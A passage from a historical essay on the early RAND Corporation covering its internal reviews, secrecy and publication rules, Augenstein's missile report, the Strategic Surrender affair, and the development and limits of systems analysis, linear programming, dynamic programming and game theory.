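The majority now decides between each pair of options. Groups 1 and 3 prefer fighting to negotiating, groups 1 and 2 prefer negotiating to withdrawing, and groups 2 and 3 prefer withdrawing to fighting. The majority's preferences therefore go in a circle. A utility function would have to give fighting a higher number than negotiating, negotiating a higher number than withdrawing, and withdrawing a higher number than fighting, which is impossible. So the country as a whole has no utility function, even though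 each group's preferences are consistent.

Mathematicians had known about such circles since the eighteenth century. Arrow proved that no alternative to majority voting can avoid them without giving up something important. Economists now usually state his theorem in terms of four conditions that a rule for combining individual rankings should meet. The rule should work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should place it higher. The collective ranking of two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two. No single person's preferences should always prevail. When there are at least three options, no rule can meet all four conditions and always produce a consistent ranking.

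An analyst may still treat the United States as a player in a game, since a small group of leaders may decide for the country, or people's preferences may be similar enough to avoid a circle. But the analyst has to explain whose preferences the country's utility function represents, which was more or less what had bothered Helmer.

The example shows RAND's arrangements at their best. Helmer, a philosopher in the mathematics department, asked a question about the Soviet Union, and Arrow, a visiting economist, happened to know the relevant literature. Arrow finished his answer during another summer visit, and the Cowles Commission published it as a book in 1951. People remember the example because it turned out so well. Most of Helmer's conversations with summer visitors presumably led nowhere, and nobody recorded them.

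### Murder boards

Before a study left RAND, other researchers looked for flaws in it. Staff passed drafts around for comments, which Asterisk describes as copious and combative, and new ideas had to survive "murder boards", panels of colleagues whose job was to attack them. Barlow also remembered critical internal reviews, but said managers did not press for any particular result.

In 1956 the economist Charles Wolf presented his first RAND study, which used a model to relate American aid in South and Southeast Asia to economic growth and election results. Collbohm disliked foreign aid and was plainly unconvinced. He telephoned Wolf afterwards and said something like "Shows a lot of work, Charlie". But he did not interfere with the review, and the study came out as a book in 1960. Collbohm was less tolerant of dissent about how to run RAND. Another analyst, Bill Graham, recalled that at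 a meeting in the 1960s nearly all the division heads voted against one of Collbohm's proposals, but Collbohm voted for it and declared that it had passed.

It is hard to tell how much the reviews improved RAND's work, because little record survives of the drafts that failed. The reviews did not stop Paxson's large study of strategic bombing from reaching the Air Force in about 1950 with assumptions that Hounshell calls highly flawed. RAND may have tightened its reviews afterwards. Reviews could also be unfair to new ideas. Carl Builder, in RAND's anniversary volume, pointed out that a radical proposal can make a specialist's knowledge less valuable, so the specialists best qualified to judge it may have a reason to resist it.

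### A shared outlook

A murder board is unlikely to question an assumption that all its members share. At the 1947 conference, Weaver opened by saying he assumed that everyone in the room was devoted to "what can broadly be called the rational life". Most of them probably were, since RAND had chosen the guests. People who joined later also knew roughly what they were joining. The writer Alex Abella, quoted in Asterisk, says that RAND had no test of ideological correctness and did not need one, because recruits already accepted its view of the struggle with the Soviet Union.

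In 1951 Nathan Leites, a political scientist at RAND, published a book that derived rules of Soviet conduct from the writings of Lenin and Stalin. Hounshell researched RAND for four years, and every member of the 1950s research staff he came across praised the book. He may have heard mostly from people who had been happy there. Even so, their agreement is surprising, because they argued about almost everything else and the book dealt with Soviet intentions, on which hard evidence was scarce.

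The staff were also nearly all men. The anniversary volume names 18 scholars who pioneered RAND's research on communist countries, and three of them were women: Margaret Mead, Alice Langley Hsieh and Nancy Nimitz. RAND could be flexible when it did hire a woman. The physicist Phyllis Greifinger was pregnant when she moved to California in 1955, and she got a consulting job in the engineering department that let her choose her hours and work from home. She too got the job through an acquaintance, a former fellow student who worked in RAND's physics department. Recruiting through acquaintances is quick, and an employer can learn more from a colleague's recommendation than from a written application, but in physics and engineering in the 1940s and 1950s it also tended to bring in more men.

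New staff also needed a security clearance, and the government decided who got one. Greifinger waited for hers in a rented office. Bellman nearly lost his in the 1950s, and some of his colleagues avoided him. He had named several communists from his Princeton days to the FBI, and his autobiography does not make clear whether colleagues shunned him as a suspected communist or as an informer. He kept his clearance in the end, and during his thirteen years at RAND he developed dynamic programming, a method for making the best sequence of decisions as conditions change. A less distinguished researcher under the same suspicion might have lost the clearance, and people with doubts about the Cold War had good reason not to apply.

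## What RAND could know and what it could publish

Security clearances like the one Bellman nearly lost gave RAND's researchers access to military secrets but also limited what they could publish. The limits hardly mattered in mathematics, but they mattered a great deal in strategy, where some studies did not become public for decades.

### The document series

RAND issued its work in several series, and the letter in front of a document's number was a rough guide to its purpose:

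- R stood for Report. RAND's catalogue entry for Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues' *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), the bomber basing study, describes the series as the main one for major findings and final research. It ran from 1948 to 1993.
- RM stood for Research Memorandum, which was a working paper. The cover of Baldwin and Davis's *Preservation of Tactical Air Combat Potential in Western Europe* (1954) has a warning that the contents might change or disappear at any time, so readers needed RAND's permission to quote them.
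- P stood for Paper, usually a talk or article that a researcher had written for people outside RAND.
- D stood for Document, which was meant for colleagues. RAND marked Wohlstetter and Hoffman's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) "For RAND Use Only", and staff could not quote or cite it in anything they sent outside.

The D papers let people share unfinished work with each other. Wohlstetter and Hoffman called their analysis a first and "somewhat primitive" look at how to protect bombers from missiles. They also wrote more freely than they might have in a formal report. Radar near the targets would give two and a half to three minutes' warning of a missile, which they said "would barely permit even prayer".

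The government's classification system, not these letters, determined whether a document was secret. From 1953 the system had three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A Report could be public or Top Secret, and a D paper could be unclassified but still off limits to outsiders. Some documents had both kinds of restriction. Lamar and Oberste-Lehn's *Operation Cliff Dweller* (1960), on where to build hardened aircraft bases, was both Confidential and for RAND use only. The Air Force declassified it in October 2018.

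### Who approved release

An author therefore had to satisfy both RAND's managers, who controlled RAND's own restrictions, and the government, which decided whether to declassify. The same division still applies to old papers. When RAND (2021) published one of its internal documents, it noted that the document had been reviewed by RAND and by any government authority that controlled the contents.

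The managers' control seems to have been fairly loose. In July 1958 Herman Kahn issued "Why shelters?", a paper that argued strongly for protecting missiles and bombers with hardened structures. According to Hounshell, Kahn implied in the preface that Larry Henderson, one of the research managers, was unhappy about its distribution outside the Air Force. George Clement, another researcher, thought the paper "undesirable" on the whole. Kahn issued it anyway and reported their objections to his readers.

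The Air Force could also limit who saw a study, even within the government. The cover of RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), which followed up the basing study, allowed authorised readers to use the report but not to pass it on. It also barred distribution to abstracting agencies, which compile summaries of new research, so an outsider would have had trouble finding out that the report existed.

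RAND's anniversary volume describes two cases in which officials used this power against findings they disliked. In the late 1950s, a team under Fritz Sallagar used an imaginary crisis in Iran to study how a limited nuclear war might start and unfold. The Air Force was then focused on intercontinental war, and the Air Staff delayed the team's reports but eventually distributed them. Another team questioned NATO's "tripwire" strategy, under which a Soviet attack on a fairly small force in Europe would set off nuclear retaliation. The researchers waited idly in Paris for a week before the Supreme Allied Commander reluctantly let them present their results. Officials eventually gave way in both cases, and an anniversary volume would be much less likely to include cases in which they did not.

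### Open methods and secret findings

By 1962, Bellman had produced about 75 unclassified Research Memoranda and about 250 Papers, or roughly one document every two weeks. Most of the Papers appeared in the open literature. George Dantzig, who joined RAND full-time in the early 1950s, wrote more than seventy memoranda and papers at RAND, almost fifty of which appeared in journals of operations research and applied mathematics.

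Dantzig developed his most famous result, the simplex method for linear programming, while advising the Air Force and consulting for RAND. The method finds the best use of limited resources when costs and benefits rise in proportion to the amounts used. His paper on it stayed classified until 1951.

A small example shows why there was little reason to keep such a method secret. Suppose an air force has 10 crews and 18 loads of fuel. A short flight needs one crew and one load of fuel and delivers 3 tons of cargo. A long flight needs one crew and three loads and delivers 5 tons. On a graph, the possible combinations of flights fill a four-sided area, and one of its corners always gives the best result. The simplex method starts at a corner, moves to a better neighbouring corner, and stops when neither neighbour is better. Here it can start with no flights, move to six long flights, which deliver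 30 tons, and then move to six short and four long flights, which deliver 38. The only other neighbour, ten short flights, delivers 30, so 38 tons is the most the air force can deliver. Dantzig could have explained the same procedure with loaves and cakes instead of aircraft, so an enemy who read it would have learned nothing about American bombers.

The conclusions of a strategic study depended on facts such as where the bombers were, how many there were and how long they needed to take off. The study needed those facts to be convincing, but they would also have made a published version useful to the Soviet Union.

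The basing report by Wohlstetter and colleagues is a good example, though its declassification date is unclear. Wohlstetter and Hoffman cite it with the number TS-972, which almost certainly means that it was Top Secret. Its title page shows a second printing in June 1962 but no date of declassification. RAND could have made that printing for readers with clearances, but a reprint after eight years makes more sense if the report had just become available to more people. The best estimate is therefore that it became public in about 1962, and in 1966 at the latest, since Smith had discussed the study in his book on RAND by then.

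Other studies stayed classified longer, for reasons that had little to do with their sensitivity. Baldwin and Davis's memorandum was only Confidential, the lowest level, but the Air Force did not declassify it until October 2017, 63 years after they wrote it. A likely reason is that historians and RAND alumni asked for the famous reports, and there was little demand for one about defending individual air bases in 1954.

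RAND mostly published its methods and classified its findings, but there were exceptions both ways. Hounshell notes that RAND's classified index lists more work on game theory than the public one does. Researchers on the Soviet Union often worked from Soviet publications, so they could publish books even on subjects close to strategy, such as Soviet military thought and atomic energy. F.J. Krieger finished a survey of Soviet space science immediately after the Sputnik launches in 1957, and a commercial publisher released it as a book the next year. Burton Klein's argument about weapons development appeared in two classified Air Force briefings and in his *Fortune* article, which in Hounshell's view contained the essence of both briefings.

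### Atomic secrets

RAND had poor access to atomic secrets at first. The Atomic Energy Commission had a legal monopoly on atomic weapons and materials, and it restricted the data RAND could see. This seriously handicapped an organisation that was supposed to plan atomic air warfare.

RAND's nuclear physicists, whose consultants included Edward Teller, Luis Alvarez and Edwin McMillan, worked for several years on a bomber with a nuclear engine. They thought one design, the Percojet, could evade radar and reach any target in the Soviet Union. More careful studies showed that radiation from the engine would probably kill the pilots before they reached the target.

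In 1950, President Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb and the start of the Korean War changed the commission's attitude. It now wanted more help with research, so it built closer ties with RAND's nuclear physicists. Sharing its secrets required stricter security, including the physicists' electronic door, and Hounshell says that this security eventually isolated the Nuclear Physics Department from the rest of RAND.

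These restrictions hampered the rest of RAND's work. Studies of bombing and air defense depended on estimates of how powerful future bombs would be, how much they would weigh and how many there would be. The people who knew most about the bombs' power and weight could not discuss them freely with the people doing the studies.

### Augenstein's missile report

RAND gained most from its access to atomic information when someone outside the Nuclear Physics Department could use it. On 8 February 1954, Bruno Augenstein of the Electronics Department finished a Top Secret report that proposed a new program for an intercontinental ballistic missile.

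The main objection to such missiles was that they were too inaccurate. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the missiles would land. For a missile fired over 5,500 nautical miles, Wohlstetter and Hoffman assumed a CEP of about three nautical miles, or 18,000 feet. An early atomic warhead that missed by this much would usually leave the target unharmed.

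Augenstein had seen data suggesting that hydrogen bombs would be both more powerful and more compact than people had expected. A compact bomb could fit on a missile, and a powerful one could miss by miles and still destroy the target. The standard formula for the chance of destroying a small target is

P = 1 − 0.5^(R/CEP)²

where R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. Wohlstetter and Hoffman's internal paper, dated a week before Augenstein's report, has figures that show how much this matters. Against a bomber parked in the open, a 10-kiloton bomb, somewhat smaller than the one dropped on Hiroshima, has a lethal radius of about 3,600 feet. With a CEP of three nautical miles, its chance of destroying the bomber is less than 3 percent. A 500-kiloton bomb has a lethal radius of about 17,400 feet, and its chance is nearly 50 percent. An attacker would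 need about 23 of the small warheads to match one of the large ones, without any improvement in guidance.

Augenstein finished the report a few weeks before the United States began testing hydrogen bombs light enough to deliver, in March 1954. He was therefore relying on what weapons scientists expected, which no one outside the secret program could have known. Hounshell writes that Augenstein finished before the United States had tested its hydrogen bomb, which is slightly wrong, because the country had exploded a hydrogen device in November 1952. That device was the size of a small building, and no missile could have lifted it.

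In 1953 RAND presented its findings to the Teapot Committee, which was reviewing missile programs for the secretary of defense. Soon after Augenstein's report, the committee made recommendations that closely matched RAND's, and the Air Force went ahead with the missile. Augenstein wrote this account himself, in RAND's anniversary volume, but he quoted an independent judge, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who called the report "the single most crucial document of the missile age". The committee's agreement with RAND is less impressive because its chairman, John von Neumann, was a RAND consultant. He and RAND had access to much of the same information and could easily have reached the same conclusion together.

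Several officials and committee members then asked Collbohm whether RAND would take charge of the missile's systems engineering. He refused because he thought it would change RAND too much. Augenstein reports that some staff thought this concern was overstated, but the job would have given RAND a stake in a weapon it was supposed to compare with others.

The government declassified the report in April 1974, with some passages removed. By then American missiles had been on alert for well over a decade.

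### How strategists reached the public

Researchers who wanted a public audience had to write a version of their argument that they could release. One way was to write a Paper and then publish it in a magazine. In 1960 Albert Wohlstetter answered a general's defense of overseas bases in a Paper, *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, and the Air Force's unofficial magazine printed the same text that May as *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*. His better-known 1959 article on the difficulty of maintaining deterrence made the general case for protecting bombers several years before the basing report became public.

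RAND analysts could also publish through Congress. Henry Rowen, who co-wrote the basing study, prepared *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's* (1960) for the Joint Economic Committee. The Government Printing Office sold it for 25 cents. Senator John F. Kennedy, who won the presidency that November, sat on the committee.

Researchers could also use history to discuss a current danger. RAND's secret 1956 report used the attack on Pearl Harbor to argue that an enemy might take risks that American planners thought unreasonable. A footnote referred readers to a forthcoming unclassified study by Roberta Wohlstetter, which became a well-known book on why the warnings failed.

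Other strategists wrote books in their own names. Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War*, about fighting and surviving a nuclear war, with Princeton University Press in 1960. RAND had issued parts of it as memoranda and Papers, but Hounshell points out that the book was not an official RAND product. Kahn could therefore say what he liked without RAND having to defend it, although readers still associated the book with RAND. Some of the research behind his views remained secret for much longer. A 1958 volume of papers from the civil defense study he directed was still classified when Hounshell wrote in 1997.

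By the time McNamara became Secretary of Defense in January 1961, much of RAND's strategic thinking from the 1950s was available in bookshops. The public could read the arguments, but usually not the calculations behind them.

### The *Strategic Surrender* affair

RAND's greatest political trouble over a publication in this period came from an openly published book. Paul Kecskemeti, of RAND's social science staff, had been working part-time on a history of surrender since the Truman administration. Stanford University Press published it in 1958 as *Strategic Surrender*, priced at five dollars according to Amrine's review in *Air Force* magazine.

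Most of the book is about the surrenders of France, Italy, Germany and Japan in the Second World War. *Concluding a War*, a review in the *New Leader*, counted 184 pages on those four cases. Kecskemeti asked why a country stops fighting while it can still resist. The loser's remaining forces give it something to bargain with, because the winner would suffer losses in destroying them. Japan was a clear case in July 1945, when its navy was beaten but it still had a large army in the field.

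Kecskemeti then asked what nuclear weapons would change. A full-scale nuclear attack might leave the loser with no working society to hand over, and so with nothing to bargain with. But the threat of one might make a country surrender before the war began. He advised Americans to be less hostile to compromise and less fond of extreme solutions. American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004) calls this his most aggressive suggestion.

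In August 1958 Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general, wrote in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* that the Defense Department had three nonprofit agencies studying whether the United States could survive a nuclear attack, and that one of them was studying when surrender would be advisable. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force and a likely presidential candidate, put the article in the *Congressional Record* to support his criticism of Eisenhower's defense policy. Newspapers reported that Eisenhower was furious.

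Republican leaders and the Defense Department explained that Kecskemeti had written a history, but Senator Richard Russell of Georgia was not satisfied. He said he had no objection to studies of ancient surrenders but would not pay for one about the United States, and he proposed an amendment to ban such studies. Senators who thought the proposal absurd could not easily oppose it, because a vote against it would look like a vote for surrender. One asked whether Congress would also need to forbid the president to paint the White House green if a newspaper reported that he planned to. Time magazine called the dispute the year's silliest issue. The Senate passed the amendment by 88 votes to 2.

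The measure was binding law, although Asterisk calls it a resolution. Section 1602 of *Public Law 85-766* (1958) bars the use of federal money to study "when and how or in what circumstances" the government should surrender to a foreign power. It also cuts off the salary of any official who arranges such a study. The ban was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026.

RAND seems to have taken the blame for another agency's work. In a later letter, *More About Strategic Surrender*, Phillips explained that the surrender study he had in mind came from an agency he had not named. Readers had assumed he meant RAND because of Kecskemeti's title. *American Diplomacy* accepts the Republican leaders' statement that no government surrender study existed. Phillips had his own article to defend, but he is more convincing on this point. He cited a senator's account of a briefing in which a Defense Department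 official described a study of the conditions under which either country might have to surrender. *Air Force* magazine, which had denied that such a study existed, printed his letter and conceded that it did.

By Asterisk's account, the affair taught RAND's managers that a deliberate misreading of their work could threaten their funding, and that they had to consider domestic politics before publishing. The article also gives it as one reason RAND later became more cautious and less creative. The first claim is plausible, since any manager would have drawn that lesson from an 88–2 vote. The second is hard to reconcile with RAND staff's publications over the next two years, which included Wohlstetter's article, Kahn's book and Bernard Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age*. The managers may have become more careful in 1958, but they did not stop their strategists from publishing on nuclear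 war.

### Whether secrecy or openness did more for quality

RAND could not have done some of its most important work without secret information. Augenstein's report is the clearest case, but access also let researchers find mistakes in the government's secret analysis. RAND's 1956 report criticised official war games, including some at the highest levels, in which the United States always managed to retaliate after a Soviet attack. The players had assumed that the bombers would get enough warning, but a sensible enemy would try to go around the radar. Outsiders could not have made that criticism because they did not know how the games worked.

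But these benefits came from access to information, and they do not show that keeping the results secret made the work better. Secrecy did have some value, because it was a condition of getting the information and it let people criticise the Air Force without embarrassing it. But it also meant that fewer people could find mistakes.

The mathematicians had the best arrangement because they published in the journals of their own disciplines, which Hounshell credits with keeping standards high. Anyone who doubted one of Bellman's proofs could check it, even without a clearance or any connection to RAND.

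The strategists had fewer critics. The basing study was checked more than most. Andrew Marshall and two colleagues commented on a draft, a separate RAND team confirmed the results on bombers based in the United States, and an Air Staff committee wrote its own analysis in 1953. These readers were knowledgeable, but they all worked for RAND or its client. American Heritage argues that the closed atmosphere in Santa Monica encouraged the belief that RAND's way of thinking about the bomb was the only legitimate one.

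Publication would not have corrected every error. In 1956 RAND expected the Soviet Union to have intercontinental missiles by 1960–61 and regarded its assumptions about Soviet strength as cautious. The Soviet Union had only a handful by then, as satellite photographs soon showed. Outside critics in 1956 had no better numbers, so RAND needed better intelligence to correct its estimate. Outsiders could have helped more with questions that did not depend on secret numbers, such as whether Soviet leaders would attack whenever the odds looked good enough.

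On balance, openness improved the quality of RAND's work more than access to secrets did, though that access did more to make the work important. RAND's strategists could have published their central arguments years earlier without revealing base locations or bomb yields, as Wohlstetter showed when he published his in 1959. Until then, critics of deterrence theory outside the government could see very little of RAND's reasoning.

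## Systems analysis: from failed grand studies to smaller questions

The reasoning that outsiders could not see was often a systems analysis, which compared whole future forces or weapons by their cost and effect under uncertainty. RAND hoped its first two large systems analyses would lead to a general science of air warfare, but neither did. It had more success after 1951, when it turned to smaller questions, though these left out some things that mattered.

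### How a systems analysis works

In August 1955 the head of RAND's Economics Department described the method to a meeting of operations researchers in Los Angeles. Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, saw no sharp boundary between operations research and systems analysis, because both have the same five elements. One of his examples was how to get American bombers to targets deep in the Soviet Union:

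- The objective is what the Air Force wants to achieve, here the destruction of those targets.
- The alternatives are the ways to do it. The Air Force could keep medium-range bombers at overseas bases, use those bases only for refuelling stops, build very large bombers, refuel smaller ones in the air, or have large aircraft carry small ones part of the way.
- The costs cover everything each alternative needs, including tankers, bases and crews.
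- The model is a set of equations that connects these things. It might relate the number of bombers that arrive to the distance they fly and the defenses they meet.
- The criterion is the rule for choosing, such as the most targets destroyed for a given budget.

The analyst then changes the assumptions to see whether the same alternative is still the best. Fisher (1966), in *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis*, thought analysts could contribute most by doing this, since it was extremely hard to find a true optimum for a long-range military decision. In the bomber example, Hitch reported that some systems were two to five times as good as others that had enthusiastic advocates.

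Systems analysis differed from wartime work mainly in how many variables it left open. A wartime analyst might have asked which formation bombers should fly over Germany. The aircraft were B-17s, and their number, their bombs, the targets and the German defenses were all fixed. Only the formation and perhaps the flight path could vary, so there were at most sixteen cases to compare. But a systems analyst planning ten years ahead could treat almost nothing as fixed. Ten variables with two possible values each give 1,024 cases, and ten with four values each give more than a million.

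Faster computers helped, but somebody still had to find the data for every case. Analysts therefore had to leave out most variables, and they chose which ones mostly by judgement. Hitch thought most of the failed analyses went wrong in this choice.

They also couldn't use a best guess for every unknown. If an analysis depends on ten independent guesses, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

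An analyst who works out every case still has to choose which force to buy. Suppose, to put invented numbers on another of Hitch's examples, that one bomber force needs overseas bases. It could destroy 100 targets if allies provide the bases and 5 if they don't. A long-range force could destroy 50 either way. If the chance of getting the bases is 80 percent, the first force destroys 81 targets on average (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 5). An analyst who maximises the average will choose it and accept a one-in-five chance of destroying only 5 targets. One who looks only at the worst case will choose the long-range force, even though it would destroy 50 fewer targets if allies provide the bases, as they probably will.

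Hitch found neither rule satisfactory. He preferred to look for a third option that did well in both cases, such as bombers that normally used overseas bases but could also fly from the United States and refuel in the air. He suggested that prompting people to invent such systems might be the most valuable thing an analysis did.

### Paxson's bombing study

Edwin Paxson led RAND's first large systems analysis. His team tried to find the best force for bombing the Soviet Union and calculated results for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. They finished under great pressure, just after the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test. Hounshell, drawing on research by the historian David Jardini, calls the study a debacle.

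Paxson had assumed the campaign would be a single strike, and he looked for the force that would do the most damage per dollar. His answer was a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers much like those of the last war. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, had wanted RAND to recommend a bomber that far outperformed existing ones, and they hated the study.

Paxson had ignored how little fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in an atomic bomb) the United States had, so a huge fleet would have had very few bombs to carry. This was a much better reason to reject his calculation than a pilot's taste for advanced aircraft.

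In a hypothetical example, the Air Force has a budget of 100 and can buy either cheap or expensive bombers, each carrying one bomb.

| | Cheap bomber | Expensive bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of getting through | 30% | 80% |
| Number the budget buys | 100 | 25 |
| Bombs delivered with unlimited bombs | 30 | 20 |
| Bombs delivered with only 25 bombs | 7.5 | 20 |

With unlimited bombs, the cheap fleet is 50% more effective than the expensive one. With only 25 bombs, the expensive fleet is more than twice as effective, because 75 of the cheap aircraft have nothing to drop and most of the bombs the others carry never arrive. The two fleets are equal at about 67 bombs (20 ÷ 0.3), so an analyst would only need to know whether the stockpile was above or below that number.

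The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but "most damage per dollar" is a sensible criterion only if money is the Air Force's scarce resource, and crews matter too. If every bomber that fails to get through is lost, the cheap fleet loses 70 crews in the unlimited case and the expensive fleet loses 5.

RAND's staff called this difficulty the specification problem. They had to decide what an analysis should maximise or minimise, and a wrong choice made a correct calculation misleading. Hitch called it the criterion problem and said that using a bad criterion was the same as answering the wrong question. Secrecy may have made Paxson's mistake more likely, because the Atomic Energy Commission was still restricting what RAND could learn about atomic weapons.

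### The Air Defense Study

RAND reviewed its methods at length and then tried again, this time on the defense of the United States against Soviet bombers. It assigned a large team under Ed Barlow to the problem in July 1950 and reported in October 1951.

RAND's *Air Defense Study* (1951) describes how the project grew. The team wanted to recommend a range for an interceptor, a fighter that attacks bombers. The best range depended on where the targets were, which way the bombers would come and how early radar would detect them, so the team had to study where to put radar stations and what they would cost. The range might also depend on the interceptor's weapons, which meant analysing the air battle, and on whether there were missiles around the cities. Eventually the team decided they had to analyse all of air defense at once.

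They estimated results for 1953, 1955, 1957 and 1959. They judged the best weapon to be the one that gave a given amount of protection to American targets at the lowest cost, counting wages and living quarters as well as equipment. To combine purchase and running costs, they usually added a quarter of the initial cost to each year's operating cost, as if the equipment would last four years.

After all this work, the interceptor's range turned out to matter very little, since interceptors did about as well with a combat radius of 150 miles as with 350. Low-flying bombers were a much bigger problem, because radar had trouble picking them out from the ground.

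Hitch described another useful finding, from "a RAND defense study of several years ago" that was probably this one. Some interceptors carried enough weapons for a 50 percent chance of shooting down a bomber. This looked excellent to officers who remembered the Second World War, when bombers came back night after night and moderate losses added up. But an atomic attack might come only once. Buying an interceptor and getting it into position was also very expensive, while extra weapons cost almost nothing by comparison. The analysts found that more weapons would raise the chance of a kill by nearly half and reduce the aircraft's performance by only about 5 percent. Hitch was sure that some officers had worked this out for themselves, but the Air Force changed its practice only after RAND presented the analysis.

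Barlow's team was frank about the weaknesses of its work. Their cost estimates were too low, partly because they came from manufacturers' bids. They had almost no data on how interceptors performed against low-flying aircraft, had to guess at Soviet bombers and bomb stockpiles, and could not quantify the effects of electronic jamming. They trusted fairly small differences between two versions of the same weapon, but advised readers to disregard a difference between dissimilar weapons unless one was at least three to five times better. That was awkward because a study of the whole system was supposed to be especially good at comparing dissimilar weapons, such as guns, missiles and interceptors.

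The specification problem came back in a different form, because the team focused on damage they knew how to measure. They could count destroyed buildings for industry and people made homeless for cities, but they found no good measure of damage to SAC's airfields, because the bombers might take off before the attack arrived. They therefore put SAC's bases on their maps but did not analyse an attack on the bomber force separately, although that danger was at the center of RAND's later basing study.

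Hounshell counts this study as a failure too, because it did not produce a workable general approach to air warfare. That is a fair judgment of its grand ambition, but its advice on radar and interceptors seems to have been quite good.

### Suboptimisation

RAND then gave up its search for a general theory. In air defense, it planned to concentrate on "key component problems" where the benefit might be large, according to an internal letter that Hounshell quotes. Hitch called this approach suboptimisation, which means solving a smaller, well-defined part of a problem when one can't optimise the whole.

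The hard part was knowing which problems analysts could study separately. If SAC was going to keep some bombers in the United States anyway, Hitch thought an analyst could safely ask whether to extend their range with bigger aircraft or with aerial refuelling, because the answer would have little effect on air defense or foreign policy. He thought analysts could not isolate the choice between American and overseas bases in the same way, because overseas bases had political value and affected the rest of the Air Force. An analyst could still study that choice, but had to admit that the analysis left out some important factors. Hounshell lists the basing of strategic forces among the restricted problems on which RAND later succeeded, so RAND did not always stay within the limits Hitch described.

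Smaller problems also needed criteria. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that operations researchers usually adopted the first plausible criterion that came to mind. His colleague McKean (1953) elaborated on Hitch's paper in a lecture, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, and compared this habit to a football player's brilliant 90-yard run to the wrong goal.

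McKean was particularly wary of ratios. Suppose a sales department can spend 1 and bring in 10, or spend 10 and bring in 50. The first plan has the better ratio of sales to spending, but the second leaves the company with 40 instead of 9. A department head whose bosses judge him by the ratio will choose the worse plan.

He also warned that a department tends to overlook costs and benefits that fall on other departments. Paxson's study fits this description. Bombs came out of the Atomic Energy Commission's budget, not the Air Force's, so a calculation of damage per Air Force dollar could treat them as free.

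One remedy was to charge departments for what they used. The Defense Department had begun to do this with clothing, printing and sea transport, and McKean thought it would work for some things and not for others. Soldiers who buy clothes out of an allowance will probably look after them, as the department wants. But if they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from it, they might economise on weapons they need in combat.

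McKean's general rule was that an analyst working on a small problem should use the criterion that top executives would choose if they examined the problem themselves. This is good advice, but to follow it the analyst must know what the whole organisation is trying to achieve. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, a reply to Hitch's 1953 paper in the same journal, quotes his remark that only economic theory had even tried to explore how lower-level and higher-level criteria are related. Suboptimisation only made the specification problem smaller, although Hitch, according to Hounshell, saw it as a way around the problem. In 1955 Hitch said that RAND had struggled with the choice of criteria for eight years with "at best, moderate success".

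He also conceded that the case for analysing broad problems was "comparatively unproved", but argued that the alternative, expert intuition, was no better. A decision about future bombers depends on several fields of technology as well as economics, politics and military operations, and nobody is an expert in all of them. He cited television's election-night forecasts as an example. In 1952 a UNIVAC computer predicted the result correctly from early returns, but the experts thought it must be wrong and suppressed its prediction. Two years later the computer was "grotesquely wrong" and the experts did fairly well.

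### The mathematical tools

RAND's mathematical tools worked much better on narrow problems. The Korean War gave the economists more of these problems by turning RAND's attention to supply and to air support for armies.

Linear programming was useful even when it only confirmed that people already had a good solution. The Military Air Transport Service did not know how well it was assigning aircraft to routes until RAND calculated the best possible assignment and found that the service was within 5 percent of it. RAND's staff also worked on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a long list of cities. They found the best route with pins and string, but needed linear programming to prove that it was the best.

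Richard Bellman's dynamic programming is a method for planning a sequence of decisions. Suppose a commander has ten squadrons, each of which can fight once, and expects ten raids of different sizes. There are 92,378 ways to divide the squadrons among the raids. Bellman's method starts with the last raid and calculates how many bombers the commander could stop with each possible number of squadrons left. It then uses those figures to do the same for the last two raids together, and continues back to the first. This takes about 540 small sums. It works because the best plan for the remaining raids depends only on how many squadrons are left, not on how the commander used the others.

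Monte Carlo methods, in which Herman Kahn was an expert, use random numbers to imitate chance. A computer can simulate a raid thousands of times, randomly deciding which bombers get through each time, and show how much the results vary. Hitch thought this was often "an expensive frill" in long-range studies. In the invented example, for instance, the expensive fleet delivers 20 bombs on average, and luck will usually change that by only two or three. If the true chance of getting through is 50 percent instead of 80, the average falls to 12.5, and random sampling won't reveal that the 80 percent assumption was wrong.

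RAND put its greatest hopes in game theory and became the leading center for it. In the simplest games, called zero-sum games, one player gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a defender has an airfield worth 3 and a depot worth 1, but only enough missiles to protect one of them. The attacker can strike only one. If the defender always protects the airfield, the attacker will destroy the depot, and the loss is 1. The defender can do better by choosing at random, protecting the airfield three-quarters of the time and the depot one-quarter. The average loss is then 3 × ¼ = 0.75 if the attacker strikes the airfield and 1 × ¾ = 0.75 if he strikes the depot. The attacker can't average more than 0.75, even if he knows the odds.

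War between the United States and the Soviet Union resembled a two-player game of this kind, except that both countries could lose terribly, others could join in, and each side could learn and change its plans. RAND's mathematicians could not build all this into the theory, and Hitch concluded that the theory had been "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes. He also thought that planning for the enemy's best possible move was too cautious, because real enemies make mistakes. Games in which both sides can lose later became important to deterrence theory through the work of the economist Thomas Schelling.

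Still, Hitch reported one valuable result from game theory. If a country has placed its defenses as well as it can and then gets more of them, in a wide range of cases it does better to strengthen the targets it already defends than to protect new ones, as most people would. Adding defenses has the same effect as weakening the attacker, who must then concentrate on the most valuable targets to achieve anything worthwhile.

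### Planning for weapons that do not exist yet

Systems analysts also had to predict the capabilities of future weapons, and some of RAND's own economists doubted that they could. In an internal paper, *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned that under existing conditions systems analyses might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft.

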